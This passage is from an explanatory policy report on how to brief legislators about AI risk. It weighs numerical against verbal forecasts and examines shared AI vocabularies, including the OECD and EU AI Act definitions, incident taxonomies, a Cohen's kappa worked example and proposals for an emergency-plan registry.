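The report also gives some numerical forecasts, including one about whether AI could speed up its own development. This matters for safety because governments would have less time to respond to new dangers. A briefer could state the finding in vague words:

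> AI could soon dramatically accelerate AI research.

This might persuade a policymaker to put the subject on an agenda, but it is almost impossible to prove wrong and supports almost any decision. A senator who wants emergency legislation and one who wants to wait could both quote it, since "could" covers both a 1 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance.

The second version adds numbers:

In a pilot study from 2025 or earlier, two groups of forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. One group put the chance at 8 per cent and the other at 20 per cent.

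The policymaker can then compare the risk with the cost of acting. If an emergency plan is worth its cost when the chance is above 5 per cent, both groups' figures, 8 and 20 per cent, justify it. If the threshold were 10 per cent, the decision would depend on which group to believe. Neither figure would justify a measure that needed a 30 per cent chance. The briefer should explain that the figures are medians, so some individuals gave answers below 8 or above 20 per cent.

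The third version adds what the disagreement depends on:

Specialists in AI forecasting gave the 20 per cent estimate, and superforecasters gave the 8 per cent one. People who expect an acceleration think better AI will do better AI research, which will improve AI further. Doubters point out that research goals are often unclear and that new methods take a long time to test. In tests, AI agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones. When forecasters imagined AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18 per cent.

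The 18 per cent is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists had already given 20. If so, most of the gap disappears once both groups assume that AI can handle long projects. A policymaker can therefore pay for tests of AI on month-long projects and decide in advance what to do about the results. For example, once AI outperforms researchers on such projects, a law could require developers to tell the government how much of their research AI is doing. Bommasani's group recommends if-then plans like this because people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Even someone who thinks the evidence will never arrive has little reason to refuse such a plan.

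The longer version takes more of a legislator's time, and ControlAI's experience suggests that parliamentarians prefer points they can repeat. A briefer could say the second version aloud and leave the third on paper. Both should include the date of the forecasts, because AI agents have improved a great deal since then and the same people might answer differently today.

### Do numbers give false precision?

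Many organisations prefer words to numbers because numbers can create an "illusion of rigor", as *Verbal probabilities* puts it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, objecting that nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, whereas a weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain has thousands of past forecasts to check. A figure such as 8 per cent may look like a measurement when it is only an opinion, and people may keep quoting it after forgetting where it came from.

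An official who calls a catastrophe "too unlikely to justify a law" has still made a rough estimate of its probability, but the wording is too vague for anyone to challenge it. If one adviser means 2 per cent by "unlikely" and another means 30, they may think they agree when they would support different policies.

This reply justifies stating a guess openly, but it doesn't make the guess any better. Good short-term forecasts can't fully answer the objection either, because accuracy in the forecasting tournament was little help in judging who was right about long-term risk.

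Budescu and colleagues suggest matching the precision of the number to that of the evidence. For fraud that uses AI, a government with good records could give a fairly narrow range. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the briefer could give the spread of opinion and make clear that it is opinion. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the briefer could say "between 0.1 and 20 per cent, depending on whom you ask", since "about 10 per cent" would be falsely precise. When even that range seems meaningless, a briefer can describe a few scenarios and look for measures that would help in all of them.

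The event also needs a clear definition. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a vague event, "the most extreme hot nights", than when it described a sea-level rise of a stated height, although other differences between the sentences may have contributed. A 20 per cent chance of "loss of control" could refer to a deleted database or to the end of human government, so without a definition the number would give a false impression of precision.

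### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

The best evidence suggests that briefers can admit uncertainty without losing much trust, at least when they express it in numbers. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

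Reporting disagreement among experts may do more harm. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, who reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication, also in 2020, found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while news that experts disagreed often had negative ones, such as making people doubt the science. The experiments mostly involved the public, and legislators who regularly hear from rival experts might react differently.

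Even if admitting disagreement lowers trust, leaving it out of a briefing on AI is risky. Legislators hear from companies, campaigners and academics, so one who is told only one side may well hear the other later and wonder why the first adviser never mentioned it. Some loss of trust may also be justified. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, a legislator should have less confidence in any one of them.

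## Do shared vocabularies improve coordination?

A shared vocabulary saves people from explaining what they mean and can stop them from acting on different readings of the same word. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq's no-fly zone, killing everyone on board. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but the Army did not, so the Army pilots didn't think they were breaching an order about aircraft, and the fighter pilots didn't expect to meet any American helicopters. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006) use this case in *Language and the Theory of the Firm* to introduce an economic theory of technical language. The differing definitions were only part of the problem, because the services also followed different rules for the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft.

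### The cost of a common code

In the theory, a code is a set of words that sorts all possible events into categories. People can learn only so many words, so some words have to cover several events, and anyone who hears a broad word must find out which event happened. An efficient code has precise words for common events and broad words for rare ones. Groups that deal with different events will therefore want different codes.

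Suppose a cybersecurity agency and a civil rights agency receive equal numbers of reports about three kinds of AI incident: hacking, fraud and discrimination. Hacking makes up 80 per cent of the cybersecurity agency's reports, and discrimination makes up 80 per cent of the civil rights agency's. At each agency, the other two kinds make up 10 per cent each. Staff can learn only two words. If the cybersecurity agency uses "hacking" and "other", its staff have one kind of incident to consider 80 per cent of the time and two kinds 20 per cent of the time, an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The civil rights agency gets the same average with "discrimination" and "other".

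| Average number of possibilities to consider | Cybersecurity agency | Civil rights agency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency uses its own words | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both use "hacking" and "other" | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.55 |
| Both use "discrimination" and "other" | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.55 |

A common code would let the agencies pass reports to each other, but it would make one agency's own work harder. The two possible common codes are equally efficient on average, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one agency's words over the other's.

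Crémer and colleagues conclude that a common code is worthwhile when groups gain a lot from working together, when vague words cause little extra work, or when the groups face similar events. Otherwise, the groups can keep separate codes, with or without a translator who knows both. Governments sometimes choose translation. In 2023, the US standards institute, NIST, and Singapore's AI authorities published a document matching the terms of their AI frameworks, so neither country had to change its own framework.

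One of the theory's real examples is the Broad Institute, a genomics centre whose engineers and scientists couldn't follow each other's language. In 2002 and 2003 the institute introduced common terms from statistical quality control. One of its directors reported that coordination improved and managers spent less time on it. But the institute also reorganised its staff into mixed teams, which could have produced the same improvement.

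### An experiment with private codes

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer had pairs of students develop private codes in a laboratory to study why company mergers fail. Both students in a pair saw the same 16 pictures of offices. The "manager" had to get the "employee" to pick out eight of them in the right order, and faster pairs earned more money. One pair began by describing a picture at length as two men and a woman looking at charts on computers, and eventually just called it "PowerPoint". Over 20 rounds, the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48.

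The researchers then merged the pairs, so that one manager directed both a familiar employee and a new one. The average time rose to 130 seconds. All 11 merged groups were slower in their first five rounds than the pairs had been just before the merger, and even the familiar employees slowed down. The groups recovered most of the loss with practice, averaging 61 seconds in the last five of their ten rounds, compared with 52 in the five rounds before the merger.

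Group size doesn't seem to explain the delay. In five control sessions, groups of three that had built a code together from the start were about as fast as the pairs. This is good evidence that clashing codes slow people down, at least in a simple task where everyone wants the same thing. It is weaker evidence for official glossaries, because the researchers never gave a merging group a ready-made list of terms. Some participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merger, and Weber and Camerer suggested testing such remedies in later experiments.

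The participants also underestimated the problem and blamed one another for it. They predicted an average of 69 seconds after the merger, but the actual average was 86. Employees given a new manager rated that manager 4.8 out of 9 and their previous partner 6.7. One manager kept describing a picture by its coffee mugs to an employee who knew it by its cupboard, and got annoyed when she asked about the cupboard. Officials from two agencies could similarly mistake a difference in vocabulary for incompetence.

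In a follow-up, *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010), participants said how much extra pay they would want to join a merged group. They generally judged the cost of merging fairly well, but those who got the places, because they had asked for the least, were too optimistic. An agency that volunteers to share its incident reports may likewise have underestimated the work.

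### How the OECD's definition became European law

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has probably made the most influential attempt at a common AI term with its definition of an "AI system". The 2019 version drew on a standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The EU then adapted the definition for the AI Act, and the wording changed several times in the process.

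| Date | Version | Main features or changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people |
| April 2021 | European Commission's draft law | "Software" instead of "machine-based system"; adds "content" as an output; lists techniques, including statistical ones |
| December 2022 | Council, representing EU governments | Drops the separate list; requires machine learning or methods based on logic and knowledge |
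| June 2023 | European Parliament | Returns to wording closer to the OECD's; no list of techniques |
| November 2023 | Revised OECD definition | Objectives can be implicit; the system "infers" how to generate outputs; adds "content" |
| 2024 | Final AI Act | Mostly follows the revised OECD definition |
| July 2025 | Commission guidelines | Divide the definition into seven elements and exclude some simpler systems |

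Some changes to the OECD's definition reflected advances in technology. The OECD explained that nobody explicitly programs all the objectives of a language model like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. Adding "content" clarified that the definition covered text, images and video. The OECD also wanted its wording to fit the laws that the EU and Japan were developing, so the definition and the laws influenced each other.

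Other changes were about how much the law should cover. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page notes that the Council narrowed the definition. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* that a narrow definition would "dramatically water down the AI Act". A company using an older statistical method could escape the law altogether if the definition left that method out.

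The EU's final AI Act kept a phrase that the OECD had removed as misleading. The OECD's old text described systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which readers could take to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time. The OECD meant that some systems are more autonomous than others, and reworded the sentence to make this clear. The Act's wording probably does little harm, because the Commission explains that a system needs only some independence from people to count as an AI system.

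The Act's use of "infers" could cause more trouble. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) call the ability to infer indispensable, but exclude some systems that have it. These include systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", if they don't go beyond basic data processing. Long use can be a sign that a system doesn't go beyond such processing. It is therefore unclear whether a bank that uses logistic regression to decide who gets a loan is using an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Another country could adopt almost the same sentence but interpret it differently, and so regulate different software.

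A shared source of definitions can also spread mistakes. The US standards institute adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and an international standard, so a problem in the OECD's terms can reach several rulebooks. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD defined an AI model in 2022 as a representation of a system's surroundings, but in 2024 as a core component that turns inputs into outputs. The newer definition fits chatbots better, since it is hard to say what a chatbot's model represents, but anyone who consults both documents will find the same term used for two different ideas.

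### Other official vocabularies

The EU and the United States also wrote a joint glossary, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, to align how they define AI risks and trustworthiness. Its first edition, in May 2023, had 65 terms, according to Digital Policy Alert. In April 2024 the Council added 13 terms and amended 24, so more than a third of the original entries had changed within a year. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) lists "AI system" among the additions. The first edition therefore had no entry for the term that determines what the EU's AI law covers.

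NIST's glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, often gives several definitions of a term from different sources. Seeing these can help a lawyer and an engineer discover that they use the term differently, but they still have to choose one meaning for a contract or a law.

International standards go further towards giving each term a single meaning. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) unchanged, and national bodies in 34 countries must implement it, but legislators in those countries aren't obliged to use its terms. The standard also has to be updated, and work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body.

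Common definitions of AI incidents may matter most for coordination, because governments need them to exchange warnings and compare figures. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" lists similar harms but sets a higher threshold. For example, disruption of critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible".

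If a faulty AI system cut off a city's electricity for an hour, the outage would count as an incident under the OECD's definition but might not count as a serious incident under the EU's. A near miss would count as a hazard for the OECD and fall outside the EU's definition. Two countries that used different definitions couldn't compare their annual totals, even if both called the events "AI incidents".

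### Testing a definition on 100 incidents

A government can test a definition by asking two agencies to apply it separately to the same cases. For example, each agency could decide which of 100 incidents counted as a "loss of control".

| | Agency B: yes | Agency B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Agency A: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 incidents, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent. Some of this would happen by chance, because both agencies usually answer no. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

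κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

1. Each agency answers yes 25 per cent of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of cases.
2. Both would say no in 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of cases.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625.
4. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 ÷ 0.375, or about 0.47.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The agencies achieved slightly less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Of the 35 incidents that at least one agency called a loss of control, they agreed on only 15. If each agency sent an emergency alert for every loss of control, most of these incidents would trigger an alert from only one agency.

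Kappa depends on how common the category is, so a change in the mix of incidents can alter the score even if nobody has become better or worse at sorting them. Suppose the agencies agreed on 5 yes and 85 no answers, and each said yes to another 5 incidents that the other said no to. Raw agreement would rise to 90 per cent, but kappa would fall slightly, to 0.44. The original example also had a sample of only 100, which gives kappa a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.68, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement from a new definition.

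The 20 disputed incidents may be more useful than the score. If most of them involve AI agents that deleted files but were easy to stop, the agencies could add a sentence specifying how hard it must be to regain control. They should then test the revised wording on new incidents, since they will already have discussed the old ones.

Few teams have published figures on how consistently people apply AI taxonomies, and the AI Risk Repository still lacks them. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues reported very high agreement (a kappa of 0.88) for a taxonomy of 14 ways that teams of AI agents fail, but the people sorting the failures had helped refine the categories and discussed their disagreements along the way. Officials who received only the finished definitions might agree much less.

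Even a well-established official vocabulary can be hard to apply consistently. In field trials for the 2013 edition of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual, pairs of clinicians separately assessed the same patients. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. The clinicians were trained professionals, and their field had revised the definitions for decades. Officials working on AI have had much less practice with the term "loss of control", and the incidents they have to classify keep changing.

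### Adoption and better coordination

Governments' adoption of common AI terms is easy to verify because the OECD's wording appears in laws and standards, but it is much harder to show that adoption has helped governments act together. The joint EU-US glossary, for example, didn't stop the EU from passing a binding AI law while the United States rescinded its main executive order on AI. The glossary might still have reduced misunderstandings between the two sides, but nobody recorded how often these occurred before and after it was introduced.

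A more direct test would randomly assign pairs of agencies to use either a common definition or their own terms. Each pair would respond to a simulated AI incident that neither agency could handle alone. Researchers could measure how quickly the agencies agreed on what had happened, whether they sent compatible instructions to companies, and how well they contained the damage. A third group of pairs could keep their own terms but have someone translate between them. If that group did as well as the pairs with a common definition, governments might not need to negotiate a common glossary.

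For now, the case for a common AI vocabulary rests mainly on theory, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues gave a standard taxonomy a lower priority than sharing information about threats and incidents. They ranked information sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness and second for importance. This order seems sensible, since a perfect incident form is of little use if companies don't submit it. But an agency that receives forms from 20 companies can compare them much more easily if the companies all use "incident" in the same sense.

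### Whose priorities, and whose interests?

A common vocabulary can favour the priorities of the group that writes it. In the example of the two agencies, adopting "hacking" and "other" would leave the civil rights agency without a word for the problem it sees most often. Discrimination would fall under "other" in every shared table, and a legislator reading those tables might conclude that it was rare. The agencies could avoid this by adding a third word. Real taxonomies can have more than two categories, but not one for every risk, so somebody has to decide which risks get their own name.

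Early choices of categories can be hard to reverse, because laws, software and years of records come to depend on them. Revising the categories regularly helps, but frequent changes make it harder to compare years. Governments could keep the original description of each incident alongside its category, so that analysts can reclassify old incidents when the categories change.

Better definitions can't fix conflicting interests. Crémer and colleagues deliberately left such conflicts out of their model, and everyone in the merger experiment earned more by communicating quickly. Weber and Camerer mention other experiments in which people had to invent a language from symbols such as asterisks. Participants did well when their interests matched, but much worse when the sender had a reason to hide something.

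AI companies sometimes have a reason to prefer vague terms. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies gain from moving fast, while the benefits of preparing for emergencies are spread across society. Keeping their plans vague preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A company might therefore resist a precise definition of "loss of control" because it understands what it would have to report.

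Still, shared terms can be useful within a strong institution. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standard incident classifications let countries interpret a nuclear accident without first negotiating what the words mean. Countries can still classify the same accident differently. In March 2011, Japan's regulator initially rated the Fukushima accident 4 on the seven-level scale, while France's regulator rated it 6 within days. Japan raised its rating to 7 the following month. The shared scale made the regulators' initial disagreement about the accident's severity obvious to other governments.

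Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for the same set of possible emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The standard format would make gaps and conflicts easier to find before an emergency. A company could still file a clear plan and ignore it, so Mengesha suggests requiring a financial bond that the company would lose if it failed to act.
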